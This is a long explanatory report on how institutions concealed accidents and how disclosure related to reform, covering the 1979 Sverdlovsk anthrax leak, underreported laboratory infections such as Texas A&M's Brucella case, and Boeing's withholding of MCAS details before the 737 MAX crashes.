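Accusations from inside the country carried more weight. In August 1990 Natalya Zenova, a journalist at *Literaturnaya Gazeta*, blamed the military facility and called for a legislative inquiry. Doctors from the city told the Russian press that they doubted the meat explanation. Officials at the facility replied that they had been working on a vaccine and knew of no leak.

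Yeltsin's 1992 admission was important but did not settle the cause of the outbreak. He told *Komsomolskaya Pravda* that "the KGB admitted that our military development was the cause". When the interviewer asked why he had kept quiet, he answered that nobody had asked him. He published no evidence, and Meselson (1993) notes in *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* that two generals, one of them the head of Yeltsin's committee on biological and chemical weapons, still doubted that the facility was the source.

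### How the map identified the source

Meselson first asked to visit Sverdlovsk in 1983, when Soviet authorities barred foreigners from the city. The Meselson Archive's *Sverdlovsk Chronology*, a list of his correspondence, records a refusal in May 1986 and repeated requests after that. He received an invitation only in April 1992, and his team went that June and again in August 1993.

Local medical officials told the team that the KGB had taken their records. But the Russian government had used KGB records to list 68 people who had died, with their addresses, to compensate their families. Larisa Mishustina, a member of parliament who had written to Yeltsin about the families' pensions, gave the team the list. Jeanne Guillemin, a sociologist and Meselson's wife, led interviews with relatives and friends of 43 people on it, and with nine survivors or their relatives. She mainly asked where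 the patients had been in the days before they fell ill.

The team then worked out the source in four steps:

1. They plotted the probable daytime locations of the 66 patients whose home and workplace they knew, a group that included some survivors. Sixty fell in a narrow strip about 4 km long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Three of the other six had jobs that might have taken them there, such as driving a truck.
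2. They dated the exposure. Five victims lived and worked elsewhere but had attended army reserve classes at Compound 32, a base inside the strip. The classes began on Monday 2 April, and the men went home each evening. They had probably been exposed there during the day, in that week.
3. They checked the wind. The airport had recorded it every three hours. Between the start of the classes and the first illness on 4 April, it blew along the strip only on 2 April, from four in the morning until seven in the evening. For the rest of the month, fewer than 2% of readings showed that direction.
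4. They looked further downwind. Sheep and cattle had died of anthrax in six villages along the same line, up to 50 km from the compound. The first losses with a confirmed diagnosis came on 5 April.

The reservists are the most persuasive evidence because they had little in common with the other victims except the place where they spent a few days. Bad meat would also have had to reach people along a straight line that happened to match one day's wind. The meat explanation fails the hoop test described earlier because it does not fit where the victims were.

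One objection was that a leak should have made far more people ill close to the compound than further away. The team answered it with a standard model of how a plume spreads. In the model, the dose at the centre of the cloud falls by a factor of 40 between 0.3 and 3 km downwind. But the cloud widens and reaches more people, so the total dose across its width falls by a factor of only 4. The number of cases should therefore fall slowly with distance.

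The autopsies independently supported the conclusion that the victims had inhaled anthrax. Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, pathologists who took part in the autopsies in 1979, re-examined preserved tissue from 42 victims with members of Meselson's team. All 42 had bleeding in the lymph nodes of the chest, where inhaled anthrax does its damage, and only nine had it in the lymph nodes of the gut. The gut itself was damaged in 39 of the 42, but the pathologists argued that bacteria had reached it through the blood rather than from contaminated meat. They acknowledged that nobody had published a comparable study of people known to have caught anthrax by eating it.

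Meselson told the Los Angeles Times (1994) that the findings were "definitive proof". They prove that an aerosol came from the compound on 2 April, but the team acknowledged that it still didn't know what the staff had been doing there or what caused the release.

### Why Meselson first found the meat story plausible

The CIA had asked Meselson in 1980 to look at its evidence, and he was sceptical. His best argument was that people at Sverdlovsk had fallen ill over six weeks, while textbooks gave anthrax an incubation period of about a week. A cloud would have passed in hours, whereas contaminated meat could be kept in a refrigerator and eaten later. Anthrax had also long infected livestock in the region, and Soviet veterinarians had reported animal deaths before doctors reported human ones.

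Meselson also distrusted the intelligence because much of it was second-hand. Donald Ellis, an American physicist who was living in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak, had noticed nothing unusual. In 1980 Meselson saw that four of the affected villages lay in a straight line, but he thought a highway might explain it.

In April 1988 Meselson arranged for Soviet doctors to present their account in the United States. They described 96 cases and 64 deaths, and said 79 of the patients had intestinal anthrax and 17 had the skin form. Meselson called the explanation "completely plausible and consistent" with what scientists knew about anthrax, and in 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it. He also kept asking for an on-site investigation. In the Statecraft interview he remembers having no strong belief either way, which is milder than what he said at the time.

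He changed his mind because of new access and an old finding. Experiments on monkeys in the 1950s had shown that spores can survive in the lungs for weeks, and that animals may fall ill anywhere from two to about ninety days after breathing them in. Once he and others had rediscovered that work, they could explain a six-week epidemic with a single cloud. The tissue, the interviews and the wind data supplied the remaining evidence.

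Secrecy was the main cause of the delay but not the only one, because the monkey studies had been available all along. The Soviet account persuaded a careful scientist for as long as he could not visit the city, and his reputation made it more convincing to others.

### How much anthrax escaped

The amount released mattered because the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but allows research for defence. A gram or less might have come from a permitted experiment, while kilograms would point to weapons production.

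Meselson and colleagues estimated the release at between a few milligrams and nearly a gram. They worked backwards from the death rate of about 2% among workers in a workshop at a ceramics factory 2.8 km downwind. They estimated how many spores give a person a 2% chance of dying, then calculated how large a release would deliver that dose at that distance.

Nobody had measured such a small dose directly, so the team started from a US Defense Department estimate that 8,000 spores would kill half the people who inhaled them. Experiments on more than 1,200 monkeys suggested that susceptibility varies widely. In the model fitted to those results, each tenfold rise in dose raises the death rate by 0.7 standard deviations, and a 2% death rate lies about 2.05 standard deviations below a 50% death rate. The dose that kills 2% is therefore 8,000 × 10^(−2.05/0.7), or about nine spores, which implies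 a release of about four billion spores.

In other experiments, the dose that kills half of those exposed was estimated at 45,000 spores. If that is correct and everyone is equally susceptible, the dose that kills 2% and the estimated release are both about 150 times larger. The team used the two calculations as its lower and upper limits for the release.

US officials had given much larger figures. A 1981 army memorandum cited tens of kilograms, and a public report by the Defense Intelligence Agency in 1986 gave up to 10 kilograms, at least ten thousand times Meselson's upper limit. William Patrick, who had spent more than thirty years in biological weapons research, said that he and other experts "hooted" at Meselson's estimate. Ken Alibek, a senior Soviet weapons scientist who moved to the United States, said Compound 19 had produced anthrax on an industrial scale.

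Both sides may have been partly right. A plant that makes anthrax by the kilogram can still lose less than a gram through a vent, so a small leak does not show that the work was small-scale or legal. Wade asked why the Soviet Union had tried so hard to mislead people if the leak was only a research accident. Testimony from inside the programme is better evidence of what Compound 19 was for than any estimate of the leak.

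### What the bacterium's DNA showed

In the 1990s researchers found several genetic variants of the anthrax bacterium in tissue from 11 victims, which suggested a mixture of strains. Okinaka, Henrie and colleagues (2008), in *Single Nucleotide Polymorphism Typing of Bacillus anthracis from Sverdlovsk Tissue*, found that one strain predominated. It belonged to a group common in Europe and Asia, which fits a claim in Alibek's memoir that the Soviet weapons strain, number 836, came from a rodent caught in Kirov in the 1950s.

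Sahl, Pearson and colleagues (2016), in *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens*, reconstructed most of the genome from the tissue of two victims. About 1.2% of the DNA they read came from the bacterium, but that was enough to cover 99% of a reference genome. They searched for and found no mutations that cause antibiotic resistance, no genes that Russian scientists had inserted into anthrax in other experiments, and no traces of common genetic engineering tools. They also found no mixture of strains in the two samples, although they could not rule one out in other victims.

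An unmodified strain is consistent with a weapons programme. Anthrax tends to lose its virulence when scientists grow it repeatedly in a laboratory, so weapon makers had good reason to choose a dangerous natural strain and alter it as little as possible. But a natural outbreak would also involve an unmodified strain, so the genome is weak evidence of where the spores came from. The case for Compound 19 still depends on the map of victims, the wind direction and the autopsies.

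### Stepnogorsk and the ban of 1992

Yeltsin said he went to see the KGB chairman, Yuri Andropov, who telephoned Ustinov and ordered the production facilities scrapped. Yeltsin believed this had happened, but later found out that the laboratories had only been moved. To replace the lost production, the Soviet government built a new plant in the isolated city of Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. Scientists there made a strain three times as lethal as the Sverdlovsk strain. Wampler and Blanton put the plant's capacity at 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days.

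The move to Stepnogorsk made some sense as an internal fix for the accident, since a leak in an isolated place would endanger fewer people. But it made the weapons programme larger and more dangerous, and the secrecy that hid the accident also hid the new plant, which US officials and scientists did not see until 1995. In *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999), Alibek describes supervising tests on monkeys in the Aral Sea through the 1980s and early 1990s, for an agency whose network had more than forty sites.

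| | Sverdlovsk anthrax leak |
|---|---|
| Event | 2 April 1979 |
| Inside knowledge | April 1979, within the military; the date the leadership knew is uncertain |
| Exposure | 27 May 1992, public admission; 18 November 1994, proof of the source |
| Concealment period | A little over 13 years, up to the admission |
| Internal response | Production moved to Stepnogorsk and expanded |
| First external reform | 11 April 1992, decree promising to obey the treaty |

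The order of events in 1992 fits poorly with the claim that public disclosure brings reform. Yeltsin admitted the truth to Bush in February, banned the programme by decree in April and made his fullest public admission in May. The scientific proof came later, so it cannot have caused the ban. American accusations had been public for twelve years without stopping the programme, though they and the Russian articles of 1990 gave Yeltsin reasons to act.

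The collapse of the Soviet Union explains the admission and the ban better than either explains the other. It brought to power Boris Yeltsin, who had run the region in 1979 and believed that the military and the KGB had deceived him. His decree was also needed, since by his account experts stopped the work only after he had banned it.

Sverdlovsk also complicates the claim that visible harm drives reform. Dozens of people died in a large city, and the government's first response was to increase production. Everyone could trace the Thule crash to an American bomber, but the official explanation for the Sverdlovsk deaths shifted blame away from the people responsible.

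### Denials since 1992

In a 1998 newspaper interview, Lieutenant General Valentin Yevstigneyev of the Russian defence ministry again denied that the facility had caused the outbreak. He said nobody on the base had fallen ill, but the government's compensation list includes five people who lived in Compound 19. He objected that people had fallen ill 50 km away, although Meselson's team had found only animal cases at that distance. He also argued that an outbreak from a single release would have ended in two or three days, which the monkey experiments contradict, and pointed to reports of four different strains. His preferred explanation was sabotage meant to discredit the institute. According to Wampler and Blanton, the survivors had apparently still not received the higher pensions Yeltsin promised in 1992.

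*Russia's plague lab mystery* (Young, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Russian officials rejected claims that an accident had killed Daria Shipilova, a plague laboratory worker in Siberia, but did not say what had killed her. The Sverdlovsk deception is a reason to ask for evidence to support their denial, but it does not show that they are wrong.

The US government doubts that Russia has kept its 1992 promise. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*, the State Department found that Russia, China and North Korea had failed to comply with their commitments under the biological weapons treaty. The State Department (2025) covered Russia's compliance again in its April 2025 report. If the American finding is right, Yeltsin's decree stopped the work he knew about but did not permanently end Russia's violations.

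## Laboratory infections in records requests, registers and surveys

A laboratory accident usually infects one or two people, too few for investigators to find the source by mapping victims, as they did at Sverdlovsk. Outsiders mostly learn about such infections from internal records that an institution has to release on request or from reports that it must by law send to a regulator. Both depend on someone in the laboratory having written the accident down.

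### The Brucella infection at Texas A&M

In February 2006 a worker in a biodefence laboratory at Texas A&M University caught Brucella, a bacterium that causes high fevers and flu-like symptoms, while cleaning a chamber used to expose animals to airborne germs. The worker's own doctor diagnosed the infection that April, according to Campus Safety's *Texas A&M under Investigation for Missing Disease Reports* (2007).

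Brucella is a "select agent", one of the pathogens and toxins that US law controls most tightly because they could severely threaten public health or agriculture. Laboratories holding such agents had to notify the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) immediately of an infection like this one and file a full report within seven days. Texas A&M officials did neither. In April 2006, blood tests showed that three other workers had been exposed to *Coxiella burnetii*, the bacterium that causes Q fever. None fell ill, and the university did not report the exposures either.

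CDC inspectors visited the laboratory 13 days after the Brucella exposure and nobody told them about it, according to Claims Journal's *Congressional Report Questions Germ Labs' Security* (2007). The staff may not have known then that anyone was infected, because the diagnosis was still weeks away. Officials failed more clearly later, when they learned of the infection and kept it from the CDC.

The Sunshine Project, a small group in Austin that monitored biodefence research, exposed the case. In April 2007 it used a Texas public records request to obtain documents that revealed the Brucella infection, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research*. In June it learned of the Q fever exposures. On 30 June the CDC ordered the university to stop all work with select agents.

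University officials said they had thought they had to report only confirmed illnesses, not exposures. That could explain why they did not report Q fever, but a doctor had confirmed the Brucella infection, and they conceded that they should have reported it sooner. *Supplementary material for "Human error in high-biocontainment labs"* (Klotz, 2019) summarises a report from an unnamed university that closely resembles the Q fever case. Three workers had high levels of antibodies in April 2006, none could recall an accident, and the university did not investigate thoroughly. It later argued that the antibodies did not indicate a laboratory infection. Klotz thought it highly unusual that three people researching the bacterium would have caught it elsewhere.

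In late July the CDC sent 18 investigators. Their 21-page report, described in CIDRAP's *CDC details problems at Texas A&M biodefense lab* (2007), covered much more than the missed notifications:

- Researchers had run experiments with Brucella that the CDC had not approved.
- Unapproved people had gained access to select agents at least seven times.
- Three vials of a select agent were missing.
- The chamber used for animal studies opened directly into the laboratory.
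- The university had poor records of what it had corrected after earlier inspections.

The university also admitted that the infected worker was not authorised to handle Brucella. Its health and safety manager resigned, and in February 2008 it agreed to pay a $1 million penalty.

| | Texas A&M Brucella infection |
|---|---|
| Event | February 2006 |
| Inside knowledge | About April 2006, when a doctor diagnosed the worker |
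| Exposure | April 2007, release of documents to the Sunshine Project |
| Concealment period | About a year |
| First external reform | 30 June 2007, suspension of all select-agent work |

The records request led directly to the suspension, but this is weak evidence that reform needs publicity. The CDC had not known about the infections, so it might have acted just as firmly on a confidential report from the university. But earlier inspections had found problems, and the CDC had let the work continue. Publicity may have made the agency stricter, though by July 2007 the agency also had much more evidence.

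### What changed after Texas A&M

The Sunshine Project sent similar requests to University of Texas campuses. Katsnelson, in *Texas universities bombing biosafety?*, reported that officials at the Austin campus had failed to report 10 of 13 incidents over seven years. The Houston and San Antonio campuses had reported theirs, which involved exposure to anthrax and tularaemia, another bacterial disease. The comparison suggests that reporting depended on the institution as well as the rules.

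In October 2007 a US House committee held a hearing on the safety of biodefense laboratories. CIDRAP's *House committee airs safety concerns about biodefense labs* (2007) credited the Sunshine Project's "aggressive efforts" and press coverage with drawing attention to the problem. Keith Rhodes of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, testified about Texas A&M, a power cut at a new CDC laboratory and an escape of foot-and-mouth virus from the Pirbright site in England.

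Rhodes (2007), in *High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories*, drew six lessons. Three of them bear directly on concealment:

- Laboratories have to overcome whatever stops people from reporting, so that others can learn from mistakes and the public can trust that someone has examined them.
- Regulators should settle what counts as an "exposure", since confusion about the word leads to inconsistent reporting.
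- Doctors who treat laboratory staff need to know which germs their patients handle.

The other lessons concerned staff training, maintenance, and matching safety measures to the risk. Rhodes also found that no federal agency knew how many high-containment laboratories the country had. The number at the highest level, biosafety level 4, had grown from 5 before the 2001 terrorist attacks to 15, including at least one still in planning.

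Wider reform was slow. GAO's *Biological Laboratories* (2010) advised Congress on how to design a national safety reporting system and recommended three improvements to the existing system for reporting thefts, losses and releases. The health department rejected two of the three. By 2021 the United States still had no standard system for reporting all biological incidents, according to *Reporting all biosafety errors could improve labs worldwide*. The National Institutes of Health required reports of accidents with genetically altered material, but private laboratories faced fewer rules.

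An executive order that President Trump signed in May 2025 told officials to require federally funded institutions to report dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that could make a pathogen more harmful or contagious. A list of these experiments would help outsiders see where a serious accident could happen, but not whether one had happened.

### How much published reports miss

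Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023), in *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, searched journals, an infection database and online reports in English, Chinese and German. They left out exposures that did not cause infection. They found 309 infections, eight of them fatal, in 94 reports, and 16 pathogen escapes. One *Salmonella* outbreak among students and laboratory employees in the United States accounted for 109 of the infections.

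That works out at about 14 infections a year for the whole world, which is implausibly low. Chatham House (2023), discussing the same review, noted that many countries do not require laboratory accidents to be reported. *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections*, a later review by some of the same researchers (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues), covered 2000 to 2024 and found 712 infections in 250 reports, or about 28 a year. It covered only about three more years, so most of the increase probably came from a wider search or different criteria.

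Canada provides a better check because, since December 2015, anyone licensed to handle human pathogens there has had to tell the Public Health Agency of Canada about exposures, missing samples and some other events. Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues (2024), in *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins*, analysed the 928 events reported from 2016 to 2022. After the agency ruled some out, there were 361 confirmed exposure incidents involving 781 people. Ten of these led to confirmed infections and 15 to suspected ones.

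Blacksell and colleagues' worldwide search found only three infections in Canada between January 2000 and September 2021, a period of 21.75 years. The yearly rates are:

- Published infections: 3 ÷ 21.75 = about 0.14 a year.
- Confirmed infections in the register: 10 ÷ 7 = about 1.4 a year.
- Confirmed and suspected infections in the register: 25 ÷ 7 = about 3.6 a year.

The register therefore recorded about ten times as many confirmed infections a year as the published reports did, and about 26 times as many if suspected infections are included.

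The comparison is rough, mainly because it rests on only three published infections. A fourth would cut the first ratio from about ten to about eight. The two periods overlap for less than six years, and the number of laboratories may have changed. The review did not search in French, one of Canada's official languages. An infection missing from the journals was not necessarily concealed, since journals have little reason to report a routine infection from which the patient recovered in a week.

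Other evidence points to a large gap. Manheim and Lewis (2022), in *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, compiled 71 events from news stories, books, government records and journals. An earlier review of papers in PubMed, the main database of medical research, had found only three of them. The list includes deliberate attacks and weapons tests, which would not normally appear in medical journals, but most of the events were accidents.

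An older estimate of the share of infections that were published is much higher. According to *A Review of Laboratory-Acquired Infections in the Asia-Pacific*, the American researcher Pike found that 64% of known infections had appeared in print. But Pike could not count infections that laboratories hid from everyone, so the true share may be lower.

Compulsory registers have gaps too. Manheim and Lewis found that the US government's reports on select agents omitted many of the events the Sunshine Project had uncovered for the same years. In Canada, the laboratories decide what to report and rate the severity themselves.

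The Canadian register is most useful for near-misses. Of the 781 people exposed, 753 had no confirmed, suspected or symptomless infection, so the worldwide review would have left them out. Each exposure report also leads to an investigation of causes and to corrective action, so the register can be used to test whether reporting to a regulator can improve safety without publicity about individual laboratories.

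The results so far are mixed. Balbontin and colleagues suggest that these investigations may have led laboratories to improve their written procedures. Problems with procedures made up 34% of the causes cited in 2016 and 23% in 2022, but in 2018 the agency added examples of human error to the form, which may have shifted some answers from one category to another. Exposure incidents fell from 94 per 1,000 licences in 2018 to 37 in 2022. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) gives higher rates of 61.5 for 2023 and 67.5 for 2024, though the 2024 rate was not significantly different from the average for 2016 to 2023. A higher rate may mean more accidents or more honest reporting, and readers cannot tell which from the register alone.

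In 2024 the register recorded 71 confirmed exposure incidents affecting 132 people, with one confirmed and two suspected infections. Half of the reports arrived within five days, whereas Texas A&M kept its infection from the CDC for about a year.

Escapes into the community are even harder to count. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* lists 70 between 1901 and 2024, about one every 21 months. People outside the laboratory fell ill in 56 of them, and 29 involved deaths. The high share with outside victims suggests that the list misses many escapes that harmed nobody.

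The review studied seven of the 70 closely and found repeated delays in official action and communication. The seven were chosen because other researchers had already published detailed analyses of them. Delay and denial may have helped make these cases famous, so they cannot show how common concealment is. The review also notes that after the Cutter company's polio vaccine infected American children with live virus in 1955, a report linked another manufacturer, Wyeth, to 37 cases of paralytic polio. That report was kept confidential, even from public health authorities.

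### Why laboratory staff do not report

For *Results of a 2020 Survey on Reporting Requirements and Practices*, Manheim asked biosafety officers, who are responsible for safety in biological laboratories, how reporting worked at their workplaces. He sent the survey in January 2020 to the mailing list of ABSA International, their professional association. Of the 60 people whose answers counted, 41 oversaw at least one laboratory at biosafety level 3, which handles germs such as anthrax.

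Of the 60, 49 (82%) agreed that various disincentives kept workers from reporting incidents. Those 49 chose from a list, and could pick more than one:

| Disincentive | Officers who chose it |
|---|---|
| Loss of funding | 29 (59%) |
| Loss of a job | 25 (51%) |
| Complexity and difficulty of reporting, or other factors | 25 (51%) |
| Social pressure | 24 (49%) |

The same number, 49 of the 60, said workers understood that reporting protected their own safety. More safety training would not solve the whole problem, because many workers already know why they should report but have reasons not to.

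63% of the officers said that even when workers did report, the reports did not usually leave the institution. Only two said that the law required them to report near-misses. One estimated that far fewer than 5% of near-misses at their institution reached the safety office, but perhaps more than 95% of incidents with select agents did. If that is typical, the strict rules on select agents greatly improve reporting, although Texas A&M failed to report incidents with these agents.

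The survey has serious limits. Manheim estimated a response rate of about 8.7%, and nearly all respondents who named a country were in the United States. None reported overseeing a level 4 laboratory, though he suspected that some had deliberately left that question blank. The officers were also describing other people's motives. Those who replied may have been unusually conscientious or unusually frustrated, and the results could be biased in either direction.

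A smaller study looked more directly at whether workers reported accidents. At a Brazilian institute that breeds laboratory animals, workers described 29 accidents in questionnaires, and 13 of them (45%) had no official report, according to *Evaluation of underreporting occupational accidents among workers who handle laboratory animals*. Most were scratches, bites and similar injuries, so the figure is weak evidence of how often accidents involving dangerous pathogens go unreported.

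Manheim suggests reducing the fear of punishment by penalising people for hiding an accident but not for having one. The distinction is sensible but difficult to apply when a report reveals serious violations. If Texas A&M had reported its infection promptly, the CDC would still have had to deal with an unauthorised worker and an unapproved experiment.

### Why one infected worker is easier to hide than a cluster

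A single infection is harder to trace to its source than a cluster like the one at Sverdlovsk. One person with a fever could have been infected anywhere, and a doctor who doesn't know what the patient handles at work may not test for the right germ. If the person never becomes ill, only a blood test will show the infection, and the employer usually holds the results.

Sometimes a laboratory's own staff do not know that an accident has happened. Manheim and Lewis list three tularaemia infections at Boston University in 2004. In Klotz's account of what appears to be the same accident, two researchers fell ill in May and a third in September. They thought they were working with a weakened vaccine strain, but a virulent one had contaminated their supply. For some of that time, probably nobody was concealing the accident, because nobody had connected the illnesses with the laboratory.

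In a 2019 outbreak in Lanzhou, China, expired disinfectant allowed Brucella to spread through the air, infecting staff at a veterinary research institute and people in the surrounding communities. By 30 November 2020 the city's health commission had reported 10,528 cases, according to Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues (2026), in *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*. Officials could delay news of an outbreak that large, but it would be much harder to conceal than a single infection.

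Failing to report a worker's infection can also put other people at risk, depending on the germ. Brucella rarely passes between people, so the danger at Texas A&M was mainly to colleagues who went on using the same equipment. A delay in reporting a contagious disease can do much more harm. In 2004 two researchers at a Beijing institute caught severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) from virus that had not been fully inactivated. They infected six or eleven others, depending on the source, and one researcher's mother died.

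In 1990 a scientist at the Vektor laboratory in Siberia handled animal blood containing Marburg virus, a relative of Ebola, believing that six months of refrigeration had made it harmless. According to an account Klotz quotes, he felt unwell on 13 April, went home without telling the laboratory's medical service and entertained ten guests the next day. He survived and nobody else caught the virus. If he had reported his illness at once, doctors could have isolated him and monitored his family.

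### The disputed death in Irkutsk

Russian officials have denied that a laboratory accident killed Daria Shipilova, a 28-year-old researcher at the Irkutsk Anti-Plague Research Institute in Siberia. They say she died of severe pneumonia of unknown cause and that tests found no trace of plague or any other germ connected with her work. Russia told the World Health Organization that Irkutsk had no plague cases, according to The Irish Times' *What do we know about death of anti-plague researcher in Siberia* (2026).

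Some Russian media reports and local officials had mentioned pneumonic plague, a form that infects the lungs and can spread from person to person. *Russia says lab worker didn't die of plague* (Young, 2026) reports that a D. N. Shipilova from the institute had co-authored research that year involving the plague bacterium. Nearly 200 of the worker's contacts were under quarantine or observation at first, and a local news organisation reported that agents of the FSB, the Russian security service, had escorted ambulances carrying some of them. Other reports mentioned a second employee with pneumonia. On 6 October officials announced that monitoring had ended and that they had found no dangerous infections.

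None of this settles whether there was an accident. If a plague researcher died of severe pneumonia, doctors might reasonably quarantine the contacts before they knew the cause. The absence of confirmed cases among the contacts supports the official account, although prompt isolation could also have stopped an infection from spreading. Even proof of plague would not prove a laboratory accident, because the bacterium occurs naturally in the region.

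The size of the response made the Irkutsk death hard to keep quiet. At Texas A&M there were no ambulances or quarantines to notice, and the infection stayed out of public view for over a year. Questions about the Irkutsk death became public within days, but the authorities held the evidence that could answer them. Independent tests could check preserved tissue for plague, and the institute's records and a comparison with its stored strains could help show where any infection came from. More than three weeks after the death, Young reported that officials had still not explained why they had quarantined so many people.

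## Boeing's MCAS in criminal and congressional investigations

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed all 346 people on board. On both flights, software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down. Before the first crash, few 737 MAX pilots knew that the software existed. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, did know. But Boeing had told one FAA office about an important change to MCAS without telling the office that decided what training pilots needed.

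Most of the evidence comes from two investigations. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* of January 2021 sets out federal prosecutors' findings in a statement of facts that Boeing accepted as true. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) draws on about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen interviews by congressional staff.

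### What MCAS did and why one sensor was dangerous

Boeing began developing the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a new, more fuel-efficient Airbus. Boeing fitted larger engines to the 737, and their size and position made the nose pitch up in a "high-speed, wind-up turn", a sharp corkscrew turn that pilots fly to certify an aircraft but not normally with passengers. The FAA could have refused to certify the 737 MAX if Boeing had not fixed the problem.

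The remedy was MCAS, which moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down without a command from the pilots. As first designed, it could act only in that one manoeuvre, at about 60% to 80% of the speed of sound.

In March 2016 two senior managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the stabiliser at low speed. Boeing needed this to meet the FAA's requirements for how an aircraft behaves near a stall, when the wings lose lift. MCAS could now act at speeds as low as about 20% of the speed of sound. That covered nearly all of an ordinary flight, including the minutes after take-off, when a crew has little height to recover.

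Angle-of-attack sensors measure the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. The aircraft had one on each side, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor wrongly showed the nose too high, MCAS pushed the nose down without checking the other sensor. It could push for up to ten seconds, then start again five seconds after the pilots had corrected it. To end the cycle, the crew had to use two switches to cut electric power to the stabiliser.

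Some Boeing employees had seen the danger. In 2015 one of them asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test flight, another asked what would happen if the sensor gave a faulty reading, and a colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of possible failures after redesigning MCAS.

In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and called the outcome "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing included the result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA, airlines or pilots about it, although the rules did not require the company to do so.

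### How MCAS disappeared from the manuals

Boeing wanted to sell the 737 MAX as an aircraft that existing 737 pilots could fly after a short computer course, known as Level B training. Level D training would have required sessions in a full-flight simulator. Under a 2011 contract, Boeing would have owed Southwest Airlines at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA had required simulator training. Southwest had ordered 200 aircraft and had options on 191 more, so Boeing could have owed up to about $391 million under that contract alone.

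By June 2013 Boeing employees were planning to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might have a "greater certification and training impact". This concern gave staff a reason to say little about MCAS, though they were not yet concealing a known danger.

The FAA's engineers judged whether the aircraft was safe to fly, while a separate office, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, decided on training. Boeing told the engineers, but not the Aircraft Evaluation Group, that MCAS now worked at low speeds. In August 2016 the group provisionally approved Level B training, believing that MCAS acted only in the high-speed turn.

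Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, Mark Forkner, was responsible for keeping that office informed. The following account is Boeing's admission, not a court's finding about Forkner, whom a jury acquitted of fraud in 2022. On 15 November 2016 he noticed MCAS operating at low speed in a simulator. He told a colleague in an internal chat that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)", and the colleague replied that nobody had told them about the change. A senior engineer then confirmed to Forkner that MCAS was no longer limited to the high-speed turn.

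According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the two pilots knew that the Aircraft Evaluation Group needed this information and withheld it. When one of the group's staff asked Forkner about the simulator flight, he did not mention the change. On 22 November Boeing returned a draft of the FAA's training report and proposed deleting MCAS because the system operated outside normal flight. Forkner repeated the request in January 2017. The FAA published the report on 5 July 2017 with Level B training and no mention of MCAS, and US airlines' manuals and training materials also omitted it.

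In March 2016, within hours of the redesign's approval, Boeing had asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the flight crew's operations manual, and the FAA had agreed. The committee could not tell whether anyone had coordinated the approval and the request. Forkner sent the request, and his surprise in November suggests that he did not know about the redesign at the time.

### The warning that did not work

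The 737 MAX was supposed to warn pilots when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. The warning would not have stopped MCAS, but it would have indicated a faulty sensor. Because of a software error, the warning worked only on aircraft whose buyers had paid for an optional display, fewer than one in five.

Boeing did not catch the error in its own tests in 2015. The company discovered it in August 2017, three months after the aircraft entered service, and decided to delay the correction until 2020, when it planned to introduce a later model. Employees drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it. By October 2018 Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft without a working warning. The manual it gave Lion Air, the Indonesian airline that suffered the first crash, described the warning as if it worked.

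Boeing did not consider the warning critical to safety, and the FAA agreed that safety rules did not require it. But the FAA told the committee that once the warning was part of the approved design, it had to work on every aircraft. This is a clearer case of concealment than the MCAS change, because Boeing knew which aircraft had the fault and had already written the notice.

### The months between the crashes

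On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air crew flying to Jakarta struggled to counter MCAS after a mechanic had fitted a faulty replacement sensor. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit told them to use the two stabilizer trim cutout switches, and they landed safely, but the captain's maintenance entry did not mention the switches. The next day, MCAS activated more than 20 times on the same aircraft, flown by another crew, before the plane crashed into the sea.

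| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 October 2018 | Lion Air flight 610 crashes, killing 189 people |
| 6 November 2018 | Boeing tells airlines how to respond to a faulty sensor but does not name MCAS |
| 7 November 2018 | The FAA issues an emergency directive that also does not name MCAS |
| 10 November 2018 | Boeing describes MCAS in a message to airlines |
| 11 December 2018 | An FAA risk assessment estimates about 15 further fatal crashes without a fix |
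| 17 December 2018 | Boeing tells the FAA that it did not reassess failures after the 2016 redesign |
| 10 March 2019 | Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashes, killing 157 people |
| 13 March 2019 | The FAA grounds the 737 MAX |

The FAA had named MCAS in a draft of its directive and then removed the name. Its administrator, Stephen Dickson, later explained that the role of MCAS was still unclear and that an unfamiliar name might confuse pilots in an emergency. He wanted crews to recognise a runaway stabiliser and follow the procedure they already had for it.

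Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, disagreed, telling the committee that pilots could not understand what was happening without knowing how MCAS used the sensor. The symptoms also differed from those of an ordinary runaway stabiliser, which made the fault slower to diagnose. Her argument is stronger because the directive relied on pilots recognising a fault that it had not fully explained.

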